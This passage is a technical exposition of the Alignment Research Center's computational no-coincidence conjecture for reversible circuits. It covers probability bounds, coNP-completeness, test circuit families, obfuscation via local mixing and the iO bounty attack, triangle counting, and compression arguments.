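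Pr[P] ≥ ½ × 35^(−n^2),

which exceeds the naive estimate from n = 8.

| n | Naive chance of property P | Chance of the negating circuit | Chance that a given wire is always flipped | Upper limit from pairs of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10^14 | 1 in 10^576 | 1 in 10^39 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^445 | 1 in 10^4,606 | 1 in 10^155 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 16 | 1 in 10^28,462 | 1 in 10^18,864 | 1 in 10^396 | 1 in 65,536 |
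| 20 | 1 in 10^455,391 | 1 in 10^36,844 | 1 in 10^618 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

Suppose a random circuit with n = 16 turns out to have property P. An always-flipped wire is more than 10^28,000 times as likely as the naively estimated probability of P arising by pure chance, so the circuit probably has a reason of this kind. The advice could then be the wire's number, and V could confirm the claim by checking the 256 gates that act on that wire. This supports the conjecture for typical circuits with property P, but the first condition covers every circuit with the property.

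### Property P really is rare

The last column of the table comes from an upper bound on the fraction of random circuits with property P. The conjecture requires such a bound because V has to accept every circuit with P, so if more than 1% of random circuits had it, no verifier could meet the second condition.

Let X be the number of hits. A single layer of random gates makes each individual output exactly uniform, so the average of X is exactly 2^n. If the circuit is 2-wise independent, the variance of X is the same as for a random permutation, which is slightly below 2^n. By Chebyshev's inequality,

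Pr[X = 0] ≤ variance/mean² ≤ 2^n/2^(2n) = 2^(−n).

This is below 1% from n = 7.

Real circuits are only approximately 2-wise independent. If the error in statistical distance is ε, the probability that two given inputs are both hits can change by up to ε. There are about 2^(4n) ordered pairs of inputs, so the variance could grow by 2^(4n)ε. That increase is small compared with 2^n only if ε is well below 2^(−3n), which is about one in a billion for n = 10.

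Gay and colleagues' theorem about brickwork layers implies that the center's circuits meet this requirement for large n. Shuffling the wires at random, applying a brickwork layer, and undoing the shuffle gives one of the center's layers, except that up to three wires may be left over, and these can share one more random gate. Neither the shuffling nor the extra gate can reduce the spectral gap, so for pairs of inputs, each of the center's layers has a gap of at least a constant γ that does not depend on n. After n^2 layers, the error is at most about 2^(3n) × e^(−γn^2), which is far below 2^(−3n) when n is large. The probability of property P in the center's own model is therefore at most about 2^(−n) for large enough n.

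Looking at k inputs at a time instead of two improves the bound to roughly (k/2^n)^(k/2). The same theorem allows k to be about √n, ignoring logarithms. So the true probability falls at least as fast as 2^(−n^1.5), up to logarithms and constants in the exponent, and no faster than about 2^(−5.1n^2).

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, gave a different reason to think property P is rare. He called its rarity a very weak consequence of the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom permutations. Under the usual definition of pseudorandomness, however, the conjecture doesn't imply that P is rare. An algorithm can detect that a permutation has no hits only by searching for them, and in a random permutation it would need about 2^n queries to find one. No polynomial-time algorithm can make that many queries, so a family of circuits could be pseudorandom even if every member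 had property P. Hilton's inference would work if algorithms running for somewhat more than 2^n steps also couldn't distinguish the circuits from random permutations. The argument from pairs of inputs doesn't need either assumption.

### Too unlikely for any circuit

A rare property does not always need an explanation when it occurs. If each circuit has a 1% chance of having some property, about ten in a thousand should have it, and there may be no reason why those ten do. Hilton explains that the center chose property P to be so unlikely that one would not expect any circuit to have it by chance, even after searching through all of them.

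For the suggested circuits, this becomes true at n = 16, which means 48 wires. There are then about e^64,258 ways to choose the groups and the gates. On the naive estimate, each choice has property P with probability e^(−65,536), so the expected number that have it by chance is about 1 in 10^555. At n = 15 the same calculation gives about 10^8,577, so below 48 wires one should expect a great many circuits to have property P by chance.

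The number of possible circuits grows with length, so for any n, some sufficiently long circuits have property P by chance. This becomes likely only when the number of gates is roughly 2^n, up to a factor of order log n. These circuits don't contradict the conjecture, because a verifier that runs in polynomial time in the size of such a circuit can try all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, without advice. Exhaustive checking also works for small n, where it takes a bounded amount of time. The difficult cases are circuits too long to understand at a glance but much shorter than 2^n gates.

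### Versions that did not work

The center arrived at this property after several failures. Hilton describes an early version about graphs with three groups of n vertices, where each pair of vertices from different groups is connected with a probability of about 1/√n. With 10,000 vertices in each group and a probability of 0.01, a random graph has about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. A graph counted as a coincidence if it had far more, on the order of n^1.75 or above, which is ten million here. Since a polynomial-time verifier could just count the triangles, the center required one that runs in time proportional to the number of edges.

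Such a verifier exists. If the edges between each pair of groups are written as a matrix, the number of triangles is the trace of the product of the three matrices. A very large excess of triangles is possible only if some vertices have unusual numbers of edges, which the verifier can compute itself, or if one of the matrices, after subtracting its average, stretches some vector much more than a random matrix would. The advice can consist of that vector and the direction in which the matrix stretches it. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, which are related to determinants but very hard to compute. The center concluded that these settings were too simple to be interesting and turned to circuits.

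The next version, described earlier, was about ordinary circuits that always output 1. This behaviour is too common to count as a coincidence and too easy to check by sampling. The center then considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling is useless here, because a circuit may output all zeros for too few inputs to find. But deep random circuits still tended to merge their inputs, and a circuit that gives the same output for every input almost always avoids all zeros.

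Using reversible circuits solves the remaining problem because they cannot merge inputs. Sampling fails for them too. If n = 100 and a random circuit has the expected number of hits, about 10^30, the probability that a million random inputs ending in 100 zeros include a hit is about 8 in 10^25. A verifier that accepted whenever it found no hits would therefore accept practically every random circuit, which violates the second condition.

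The expected number of hits also depends on the number of wires. With 2n wires instead of 3n, only 2^n inputs would end in n zeros, each with a 2^(−n) chance of being a hit. The expected number of hits would be one, and about 37% of random circuits would have none, as in the SHA-256 example. The extra n wires multiply the expected number by 2^n.

### Why the verifier is allowed to make mistakes

A verifier that never made mistakes would settle a famous question in complexity theory. The argument starts with a logical formula made of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment of true and false to its variables meets every clause. Deciding whether such a formula is unsatisfiable is as hard as any problem in coNP.

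The center shows that deciding property P is just as hard, by turning a formula or circuit f with n input bits into a reversible circuit. The reversible circuit has 3n wires in three equal blocks, x, y and z. If x satisfies f, the circuit leaves everything unchanged. Otherwise, it negates every bit of z. When x satisfies f, the input (x, y, 0…0) comes out unchanged and is therefore a hit, so property P holds exactly when f is unsatisfiable. A footnote in the post mistakenly says "satisfiable", but the proof of coNP-hardness needs the unsatisfiable case, so the center's conclusion is right.

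We still have to check that a circuit with only 3n wires can do this. Reversible circuits normally need spare wires set to 0 to hold intermediate results, but here every wire is part of the input. Jordan had the same problem when he proved that deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is hard. He could not assume that any wire started at 0, because equivalent circuits must agree on every input. He therefore used Barrington's theorem, which shows how to evaluate a formula by repeatedly permuting five bits.

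Property P allows a simpler solution because it concerns only inputs whose last n bits, the block z, are 0. Each clause gets its own wire in z, with unused variables added to the formula if there are more clauses than variables. The circuit flips a clause's wire if x violates that clause, so z ends as all zeros exactly when x satisfies every clause. The circuit therefore has a hit if the formula is satisfiable and has property P if it is not.

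For example, the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" cannot all be true, because each of the four assignments to a and b makes exactly one of them false. The corresponding circuit has 12 wires and four Toffoli gates, with some NOT gates around them. For every input that ends in four zeros, it flips exactly one of the last four wires, so it has no hits.

A clause with three conditions needs a gate that flips a wire when three others all have the right values, which is one wire too many for a Toffoli gate. The solution is to borrow a wire from y, whatever bit it holds, and return it unchanged. Suppose the controls are a, b and c, the target is t and the borrowed wire is w:

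1. Flip t if w and c are both 1.
2. Flip w if a and b are both 1.
3. Flip t if w and c are both 1.
4. Flip w if a and b are both 1.

If a and b are both 1, w has opposite values in steps 1 and 3, so t flips exactly once when c is 1. Otherwise w has the same value both times, and any flips cancel. The last step restores w. *Ancilla-free randomized Toffoli gates and the T-count of Boolean oracles* (2026) gives the general rule that a gate with m controls takes 4(m − 2) Toffoli gates and m − 2 borrowed wires. The reduction therefore needs four Toffoli gates per clause, plus NOT gates, and fits on 3n wires.

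Property P is also in coNP, because a single hit is a short certificate that a circuit lacks the property. So deciding property P is coNP-complete.

Suppose the conjecture required V to reject 100% of the circuits that lack property P. With suitable advice, V would then accept exactly the circuits that have P, so the advice would be a short certificate that a circuit has P. As with Jordan's problem about equivalent circuits, this would put all of coNP inside NP. The two classes would then be equal, because the complement of any NP problem is in coNP and would therefore be in NP, which would put the original problem in coNP.

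Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then the conjecture is true, because some verifier accepts exactly the circuits with property P, and these are more than rare enough to satisfy it. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and so that NP differs from the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* concludes that a refutation should be hard to find, although its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

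Hilton also expects NP and coNP to differ, and thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is crucial. Nearly all random strings contain about as many 0s as 1s, but some contain no 1s. Similarly, a verifier that has to reject only 99% of random circuits may accept any circuit that looks unusual in a way that could lead to property P. For instance, if the mix of gates is far from what random choice would produce, V can accept without checking for hits.

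The amplification post examines how close to 100% one can get. V accepts a circuit by mistake when the circuit has a hit but some advice makes V accept it. Recognising these mistakes is an NP problem, so a reduction can turn any circuit C into a second circuit that has a hit exactly when C is such a mistake. The improved verifier accepts C only if V accepts both circuits. If C has property P, so does the second circuit, and V accepts both when given the right advice. If C is a mistake, the second circuit has a hit, so V may reject that circuit.

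Repeating this reduces the error to any ε above zero if each round catches at least a fixed share of the remaining mistakes. The verifier may slow down with every round, and its running time may grow exponentially in 1/ε, so the argument does not imply NP = coNP. Hilton found the amplified conjecture plausible but did not see why each round should catch a fixed share.

### Structure that makes property P likely

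Unless NP equals coNP, every verifier that satisfies the conjecture accepts some circuits that lack property P. The center gives the example of a circuit that does nothing to its first n wires and has no discernible structure on the other 2n. On those 2n wires, it behaves like the 2n-wire circuits described above, with one expected hit among the 2^n relevant inputs, so it has property P with probability about 1/e.

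About 37% of such circuits therefore have property P, and V must accept all of them. Nothing visible separates them from the other 63%. The natural advice is that the first n wires are untouched, but this is true of both groups, so V also accepts circuits with hits. Circuits with n unchanged wires make up a negligible part of the 1% that V may accept, because a random circuit in the center's model leaves a given wire unchanged at every gate with probability 70^(−n^2), which is about 1 in 10^185 for n = 10.

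The argument also applies when fewer wires are untouched. If the circuit leaves j of its first 2n wires untouched, the expected number of hits is 2^(n−j), and the chance of property P is about e^(−2^(n−j)). With n = 100 and j = 80, about a million hits are expected, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 10^455,000. Even so, an enormous number of these circuits should have property P by luck, because there are more than e^10,000,000 ways to choose 10,000 layers of gates for the remaining 220 wires. There are also too many inputs to try them all.

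V must accept these circuits too, and the 80 untouched wires may be the only thing the advice can point to. Structure can therefore be a sufficient reason even when it leaves property P very unlikely. It only has to make P likely enough that we would expect a few of all the circuits sharing that structure to have P by chance.

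## Which circuits make easy and hard tests

A circuit can test three abilities: noticing that the circuit is unusual, finding an explanation, and checking an explanation that somebody else supplies. Noticing can be easy when finding an explanation is not, as with the circuits described earlier that always preserve their first bit for no apparent reason.

The Alignment Research Center's conjecture is only about checking advice. It requires good advice to exist, but doesn't require anyone to be able to find it. A circuit whose explanation is practically impossible to find therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, although any practical tool that had to work without being given the explanation would fail on it.

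### Random circuits as controls

A detector is any method that examines a circuit, by reading its gates or running it, and reports unusual behaviour. It should report nothing on fully random circuits. This is hard because a detector that checks enough features will find some that are unusual by chance.

The center's suggested circuit with 30 wires has 900 pairs of an input bit and an output bit. A detector can use a million random inputs to measure how often the bits in each pair agree. Even if every true rate is exactly half, two or three of the measured rates will typically be more than three standard deviations from half. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%, the detector's threshold has to be about 4.4 standard deviations.

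Explanations raise the same problem. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, and for 99% of random circuits the verifier must reject all of them as advice. This is guaranteed if the verifier accepts each string for fewer than one random circuit in 10^304. Longer explanations therefore have to describe rarer structure. The verifier can safely accept the claim that one of the last n wires always flips, because for n = 10 there are only ten wires to name, and the probability that a given one always flips in a random circuit is about 1 in 10^155.

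The tester can't be certain that a particular random circuit is ordinary, but this matters little. If the circuits mix well on pairs of inputs, fewer than one in 1,000 have property P when n = 10.

### Structure in plain view

In the easiest unusual circuits, the structure is visible in the list of gates. The center's example is a circuit of 3n NOT gates, one on each wire. Anyone who reads the list can find the explanation for property P and check it.

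Affine circuits, such as those made of NOT and CNOT gates, take a little more work. Here is one with six wires, a to f, so n = 2. It has property P if inputs with e = f = 0 never give outputs with e = f = 0. The table shows what each wire holds after each gate, with ⊕ for exclusive-or. The circuit doesn't use wires c and d.

| Gate | a | b | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | 0 | 0 |
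| Flip a if b is 1 | a⊕b | b | 0 | 0 |
| Flip e if a is 1 | a⊕b | b | a⊕b | 0 |
| Flip f if b is 1 | a⊕b | b | a⊕b | b |
| Flip b if a is 1 | a⊕b | a | a⊕b | b |
| Flip f if b is 1 | a⊕b | a | a⊕b | a⊕b |
| NOT on f | a⊕b | a | a⊕b | a⊕b⊕1 |

At the end, e and f are each 0 for half of the inputs, but they always differ, so they are never both 0. For larger affine circuits, Gaussian elimination finds either a hit or a subset of the last n output bits whose exclusive-or is 1 for every relevant input. Such a subset fully explains property P, and a checker can confirm it with the same bookkeeping as in the table.

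Property P is also much less surprising in an affine circuit. An exclusive-or of some of the last n output bits is a random combination of the 3n input bits, and the chance that it doesn't depend on the first 2n of them is about 2^(−2n). There are about 2^n such exclusive-ors, and one that doesn't depend on those bits has a fixed value, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of property P, which requires one fixed at 1, is therefore about 2^(−n−1). For n = 10 this is about 1 in 2,000, compared with the naive estimate of 1 in 10^445. Random affine permutations are exactly 3-wise independent, so no argument that uses only three inputs at a time can lower the upper limit of 2^(−n), derived earlier from pairs, by more than about a factor of two.

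A verifier can accept every circuit made entirely of affine gates, because random circuits are almost never of this kind. Only 1,344 of the 40,320 bijections on three bits are affine, or one in 30, so the chance that all 1,000 gates in the center's circuit are affine is about 1 in 10^1,477.

Circuits with too few layers are also easy, but they can mislead a tester because property P is common among them. In a single layer of the center's model, each gate works separately on its own three wires. If a gate acts on one or more of the last n wires and never leaves those wires all at 0 when they start at 0, the whole circuit has property P. For n = 10, about 87% of random one-layer circuits contain such a gate. A detector that relied on the estimate of 1 in 10^445 would treat this common property as extremely rare. Each layer can at most triple the number of wires that a bit influences, so a 30-wire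 circuit needs at least four layers before every output bit can depend on every input bit.

### Structure that simple statistics miss

Some circuits, such as the mostly affine ones with 40 Toffoli gates described earlier, look random on any few inputs but fail a more sophisticated test. They show whether a detector can use more than simple statistics, and adding Toffoli gates makes them harder. The Clifford circuits with rare rotations that Dujmovic and colleagues studied serve the same purpose for quantum methods.

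These circuits can also have property P because some exclusive-or of the last n output bits is always 1. Each Toffoli gate halves the chance of this, as long as there are fewer than n. With n = 100 and 40 Toffoli gates, the chance is about 4 in 10^43, still far greater than the naive estimate of e^(−2^100).

To stop a detector from relying on the number of Toffoli gates, the tester can replace each CNOT gate with the equivalent circuit from the first section, which has two Toffoli gates and two NOT gates. A circuit with 1,000 CNOT gates and 40 Toffoli gates then contains 2,040 Toffoli gates, so counting them no longer helps. The test with 200 queries works as well as before, because the circuit still computes the same permutation. But an attentive reader would soon recognise the repeated groups of four gates, so an effective disguise has to be less regular.

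### Circuits that secretly compute the identity

A random circuit followed by its inverse computes the identity, meaning it returns every input unchanged. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post from the Alignment Research Center, gives a random circuit that computes the identity as an example of behaviour that must have a structural reason. According to the post, the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, so good toy examples would help a lot.

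Disguising a circuit can make the reason for its behaviour very hard to find, but the behaviour is still easy to notice. A random permutation on 100 wires returns a given input unchanged with probability 2^(−100), so one run is enough to notice a circuit that returns its input.

Deciding with certainty whether a circuit computes the identity on every input is as hard as Jordan's equivalence problem, because two circuits are equivalent exactly when one followed by the inverse of the other computes the identity. *Partial-indistinguishability obfuscation using braids* (Alagic, Jeffery and Jordan, 2012) distinguishes strong equivalence, in which the circuits agree on all wires for all inputs, from weak equivalence, which ignores the spare wires used for intermediate results. Deciding either kind of equivalence is coNP-complete.

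Random inputs are very good at catching a single wrong gate in a reversible circuit. Suppose one three-bit gate applies the wrong bijection. Two different bijections on three bits disagree on at least two of the eight possible inputs. A uniformly random input to the circuit gives every gate a uniformly random input, and the later gates can't erase a difference because they are reversible. At least a quarter of all inputs therefore give the wrong output, and the chance that 50 random inputs all miss the mistake is less than one in a million.

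A mistake in an ordinary circuit can be much harder to detect. For example, a circuit of AND gates might output 1 only if all 100 of its input bits are 1. Replacing an AND gate that joins two of those bits with an OR gate changes the output for only two of the 2^100 possible inputs.

Several coordinated changes to a reversible circuit can also be hard to detect. A gate with 30 controls can be built from 112 Toffoli gates by the method described earlier, and inserting it changes the circuit's output on only about one input in a billion.

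### Planting property P

A disguised identity circuit tests whether a method can find an explanation, but not whether it can notice that there is something to explain, because samples already reveal that the circuit computes the identity. Testing both requires a property that samples don't reveal, such as property P.

One way to plant property P is to build a circuit that, except for one NOT gate, uses only gates that never change whether the last n bits are all zero. These include any gate that flips one of the first 2n wires, and any gate that flips one of the last n wires only when another of the last n is 1. The tester draws two long random circuits of such gates and puts the NOT gate between them, on the last wire. If an input ends in n zeros, the last n bits are still all zero just before the NOT gate, which changes the last bit to 1. No later gate can make the last n bits all zero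 again, so the circuit has property P.

If these gates scramble their inputs as well as ordinary random gates do, the outputs for inputs ending in n zeros look random, except that they never end in n zeros themselves. When n is large, sampling can't reveal this exception, because samples from an ordinary random circuit almost never include such an output either. The structure is still visible in the list of gates, so a hard test also has to disguise the gates.

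### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The usual standard for a good obfuscator, or method of disguising circuits, is indistinguishability obfuscation. For any two circuits with the same size and function, if one is chosen at random and obfuscated, no polynomial-time algorithm should be able to guess which one it was with more than a negligible advantage over chance.

*Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (Gheorghiu, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is the best possible disguise. If some circuit with the same size and function hides a secret, the obfuscated circuit must hide it too, because otherwise the secret would show which circuit had been obfuscated. The definition doesn't require the obfuscator to hide anything that running the circuit would reveal.

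One could meet the standard by replacing all equivalent circuits with the same circuit, such as the shortest one, but finding that circuit is generally infeasible. Alagic and colleagues do something similar for limited classes of equivalent circuits by putting each circuit into a normal form. Their method needs no unproven assumptions, but it protects only circuits that share a normal form.

Jain, Lin and Sahai gave the first general construction for obfuscation based on relatively well understood assumptions. Canetti and colleagues say such constructions need so much time and space that they remain purely theoretical, and propose local mixing as a more efficient alternative. With local mixing, an obfuscated reversible circuit keeps its n wires, and its number of gates grows by a factor polynomial in n and the level of security.

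### How local mixing works

The proposal reduces disguising any circuit to the easier problem of disguising random ones. Suppose O is a method that disguises random circuits.

1. To make a random-looking identity, apply O twice to the same random circuit, with fresh random choices each time, and follow the first result with the inverse of the second.
2. To disguise a single gate, keep making identities until one begins with that gate, then delete the gate. The rest of the circuit computes the gate's inverse, which is the gate itself for the kind they use.
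3. To disguise a whole circuit, disguise each gate, join the results one by one, and apply O again to the gates around each join.

The security proof relies on Gowers's conjecture and a new assumption called split-circuit pseudorandomness. Let a circuit consist of A followed by B, and choose a random circuit R. Draw one long random circuit equivalent to A followed by R, and another equivalent to the inverse of R followed by B. Joined, they compute the same permutation as A followed by B. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the joined circuit from a single long random circuit for that permutation. Canetti and colleagues warn that there may be no efficient way to refute the assumption even if it is false, because nobody knows how to draw a random circuit that computes a given permutation.

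They also propose a candidate for O but don't prove that it works. It repeatedly picks a small group of connected gates and replaces the group with a random equivalent one. Reordering gates alone would not help. On 64 wires, about 94% of random pairs of gates can swap places without changing the result, so an attacker can undo any reordering by sorting the gates in a standard way.

The first stage, called inflationary, replaces each group of gates with an equivalent that has more gates. An attacker could still look for small groups with shorter equivalents and shrink them, so the second stage, called kneading, replaces larger groups with equivalents of the same size. This is meant to spread the redundancy over ever larger parts of the circuit, until no small group has a noticeably shorter equivalent.

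Local rewriting probably can't turn every circuit into every equivalent one of the same size. If a polynomial number of steps were always enough, the list of steps would be a short certificate of equivalence, and NP would equal coNP. Chamon and colleagues argue that equivalent circuits generally fall into separate groups, and that rewriting at a fixed size can't turn a circuit in one group into a circuit in another. In that case, local mixing can succeed only if no efficient algorithm can tell the groups apart.

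### A $10,000 test

In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, Phantom.zone and 0xPARC offered $10,000 to anyone who could undo an implementation of local mixing. They had used it to turn a random circuit with 64 wires and 1,024 gates into an equivalent one with more than 200,000 gates. To win, a contestant had to find an equivalent circuit with at most 1,024 gates.

*Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* (Killari, 2025) describes the winning attack. Killari first made a table of the shortest versions of circuits with up to three gates and four wires. A program then took groups of two to ten consecutive gates from the disguised circuit and replaced them whenever the table contained a shorter equivalent. This more than halved the circuit. Randomly reordering gates that commute revealed further matches, and eliminating unnecessary wires extended the search to groups with up to eight wires.

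The circuit shrank to 1,023 gates, and later to fewer than 800, so at least a fifth of the gates in the original random circuit were unnecessary. This is consistent with the incompressibility theorems, which allow random circuits to shrink by much larger factors.

Kneading is meant to prevent essentially this attack. The organisers acknowledged that a bug made the challenge easier, so we can infer little about a correct implementation from Killari's success. The disguised circuit was also much smaller than the proposal calls for. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the settings that Canetti and colleagues suggest would give about 17 million gates on 64 wires after a billion kneading steps.

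As a benchmark, the contest was limited to one circuit. It measured successful finds but could not measure false alarms, because it had no random circuits as controls. The organisers compared the two circuits on random inputs, which does not prove that they are equivalent. A record of Killari's replacements could prove it, since a checker can confirm each one with a small table of inputs and outputs.

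Researchers have also tried to hide structure in quantum circuits. A peaked circuit looks complicated but outputs one secret string with noticeable probability. Gheorghiu and colleagues report that several groups disguised such circuits by rewriting them, and that in most cases others later recovered the secret string efficiently. They adapt local mixing to quantum circuits but leave open which rewriting rules would make the method secure.

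### Explanations that nobody can find

A planted circuit with property P has an explanation even if it is perfectly disguised. Whoever disguises it can record the original circuit and every random choice they made, and a checker can repeat the process and compare the result with the disguised circuit. The advice can be this record plus the reason the original has P. Finding such advice from the disguised circuit alone may be infeasible, but the conjecture doesn't require anyone to find it.

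*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives obfuscation as a reason that inspecting a finished neural network could fail in the worst case. It proposes watching the network's training instead, which might supply a similar record.

The record may be enough for the verifier to accept even if the original circuit has no known explanation. The proof that deciding property P is coNP-complete builds circuits from logical formulas. If a formula is unsatisfiable, its circuit has property P, but there may be no short proof of this. If somebody disguises that circuit and makes it many times longer, the verifier can replay the record, confirm that the long circuit has a much shorter equivalent, and accept without checking property P.

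This rule would wrongly accept very few random circuits. The bound of Gretta and colleagues implies that at least 99% of long random circuits have no equivalent that is shorter by more than a factor of a power of log n. So for large n, the verifier would accept a circuit that a disguise had made n times longer. Their theorem covers gates that each act on three random wires, while the Alignment Research Center's model arranges gates in layers, so this is strong evidence about that model but not a proof. The center acknowledges that a verifier could satisfy the conjecture with advice that has no natural interpretation as a structural explanation.

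### Random circuits with property P

The circuits that would challenge the conjecture most have property P but no visible structure, and no much shorter circuit computes the same function. The ideal test would be a random sample of all circuits with property P, because nobody would have chosen the explanations in advance. The table compares this sample with the other types of test.

| Circuits | Ordinary behaviour known | Right answer known | Difficulty adjustable | Resists sampling |
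|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | for a limited number of inputs | almost certainly "nothing unusual" | by size | nothing to find |
| NOT gates, affine circuits | yes | yes | very little | no |
| Too few layers | not from random permutations | yes | by adding layers | no |
| Mostly affine | yes | yes | by adding Toffoli gates | only against simple tests |
| Disguised identity | yes | yes | by the amount of disguise | no |
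| Disguised circuit with planted property P | yes | yes | by the amount of disguise | yes, if its gates mix well |
| Random sample of circuits with property P | yes | yes | by size | probably |

Such a sample is hard to obtain. Drawing random circuits until one has property P works only for very small n. If the circuits behave like random permutations, it takes about 9,500 attempts for n = 3, 26 million for n = 4 and more than 10^14 for n = 5. For large n, it is also hard to check whether a circuit has property P, because this problem is coNP-complete.

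Another idea is to start with a circuit that has property P and keep changing gates at random, rejecting any change that destroys P. This requires checking whether the circuit still has P after every change, and some circuits with P may be unreachable from the starting circuit.

Planting the property avoids both problems, but it produces only circuits with the kind of structure the tester thought of, which may be far from typical. For example, a random circuit with 100 gates on ten wires has about a 1 in 10^334 chance of consisting of 50 gates followed by their exact inverse. A random circuit can also compute the identity because all its gates happen to act on the same five wires and cancel out overall. For any particular set of five wires, the chance of this is at least about 1 in 10^143. So a tester who plants identities by adding an inverse is using a kind that almost never occurs among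 random circuits that compute the identity.

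## Arguments and evidence for and against the conjecture

Nobody can sample a large random circuit with property P, so evidence about the conjecture has to come from simpler problems, small circuits and general arguments. For one simpler problem, counting triangles in graphs, the no-coincidence principle is a theorem.

### Counting triangles

This is the graph problem described earlier, with three groups of n vertices, where each possible edge appears with probability p of about n^(−0.5). A random graph has about n^1.5 triangles, with a standard deviation of order n^0.75. Hilton treats n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for any fixed ε > 0, as an outrageous coincidence, because it is about n^(1+ε) standard deviations above the mean. If triangle counts followed a normal distribution, a count this high would be too unlikely to occur by chance in any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs.

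The verifier has to confirm a reason in time proportional to the number of edges. Hilton's hint is to write the number of triangles as tr(ABC), where A, B and C are matrices of 0s and 1s that record the edges between each pair of groups. The rest of the argument takes a few lines. Subtract p from every entry to get A′, B′ and C′, and expand the product. Every term except tr(A′B′C′) depends only on how many edges each vertex has, which the verifier can count. The remaining term satisfies

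|tr(A′B′C′)| ≤ ‖A′‖ × ‖B′‖_F × ‖C′‖_F,

where ‖A′‖ is the largest factor by which A′ stretches any vector, and ‖B′‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of B′. In a random graph, ‖A′‖ is about 2n^0.25 and each of the other two factors is about n^0.75. Their product is about 2n^1.75, which explains the threshold.

The last two factors depend only on the number of edges. So if a graph has far more than n^1.75 triangles and typical edge counts, A′ must stretch some vector by far more than 2n^0.25. The advice is that vector and the direction in which A′ sends it, and the verifier checks both in one pass through the edges. In almost every random graph no such vector exists, so no advice can make the verifier wrongly accept.

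With 10,000 vertices in each group and p = 0.01, a random A′ stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 20. If a graph has 42 million triangles and ordinary edge counts, its A′ must stretch some vector by a factor of more than 40. The advice is 20,000 numbers, which the verifier compares with about a million edges.

As with circuits, the naive estimate is far too low because it ignores structure. A cluster of 208 vertices from each group, all joined to one another, adds nine million triangles by itself. A given set of vertices forms such a cluster with probability about 1 in 10^260,000, whereas the normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 10^4,400,000 for an excess of that size. The cluster is also easy to point out, because A′ stretches the vector that marks its members by a factor of about 206.

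The center concluded that the principle holds here for a relatively uninteresting reason: one kind of structure, an unusual vector, accounts for every large excess. The verifier hardly needs advice, since it could find the vector in slightly more than linear time by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by A′ and its transpose. Vaintrob and Bhatt's extension to permanents shows that a quantity can be very hard to compute exactly and still have an explanation this simple. A circuit can carry out any computation, so the reason for its behaviour could be much more complicated.

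### Small circuits

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's post asked why a circuit drawn at random from all depth-n circuits with property P should have a short explanation. The center replied that in its experiments with small reversible circuits drawn this way, the structure responsible for P was immediately evident. It acknowledged that larger circuits might be different. It did not say how large the circuits were, how many it examined, or what it counted as evident structure.

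Simple counting predicts this result. With n layers, the probability that at least one of the last n wires always flips is about (n/2) × 35^(−n). The table compares this with the probability that a random permutation has property P.

| n | Wires | Chance that one of the last n wires always flips | Naive chance of property P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 4 | 12 | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 26 million |
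| 5 | 15 | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 10^14 |
| 6 | 18 | 1 in 610 million | 1 in 10^28 |

From n = 4 onwards, a circuit is more likely to have property P because of an always-flipped wire than by luck, so most circuits with P should have an obvious explanation. This threshold depends heavily on the number of layers. With the n^2 layers that the center suggests for its conjecture, luck is the more likely cause until n reaches 8, so an experimenter should expect to find small circuits that have P for no visible reason.

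The experiments therefore support the claim that typical circuits with property P have explanations, which the counting already made plausible. They provide much less evidence about the conjecture, which covers every circuit with P. If one in a billion of these circuits had no explanation, a random sample would almost certainly not include one. Larger experiments of this kind soon become impractical, because finding one always-flipped wire at n = 7 would take about 18 billion random circuits.

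### Explanations as short descriptions

A more general argument for the conjecture starts from the fact that a circuit with a rare property can be described in fewer bits. Suppose there are 2^L possible circuits of a given size, so specifying one takes L bits. For the center's circuits with n = 10, L is about 21,300. If a fraction q of the circuits have property P, one can list those that do in order and specify each by its position. This takes L − log₂(1/q) bits, plus a fixed-length program that produces the list.

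For large n, the bounds on the probability of property P imply that knowing a circuit has P shortens its description by at least about n^1.5 bits, ignoring logarithms, and at most about 5.1n^2 bits. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* similarly argues that any strange property of a neural network lowers its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

Most circuits have no description even slightly shorter than L bits. There are fewer than 2^(L−7) strings of at most L − 8 bits, so fewer than one circuit in 128 has a description that saves 8 bits. This suggests a verifier:

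1. Treat the advice as a compressed circuit, and reject it unless it is at least 8 bits shorter than the usual description.
2. Run a fixed decompression program on it for a fixed polynomial number of steps.
3. Accept if the result is exactly the circuit in question.

This verifier accepts fewer than 1% of random circuits, whatever the decompression program is. If every circuit with property P had a suitable description, the conjecture would be true.

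The program that lists all the circuits with property P is too slow for the time limit because it has to test every circuit, and for n = 10 there are about 2^21,300 of them. We know the short descriptions exist, but not whether any program can decode them in polynomial time.

Decoding is fast in the familiar examples. If a wire always flips or always stays the same at each gate, the gate on that wire is one of 1,152 bijections instead of one of 40,320. This saves 5.1 bits per layer, or about 513 bits for n = 10, and naming the wire takes only four bits. A circuit that leaves 80 wires untouched and avoids hits by luck also has a short description, because the untouched wires shorten the description even though they do not guarantee property P.

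Short descriptions are sufficient for the conjecture but not necessary. A verifier can accept any convincing evidence that a circuit has some rare feature, even if the evidence is longer than the circuit. An example is the record of how somebody disguised a much shorter circuit.

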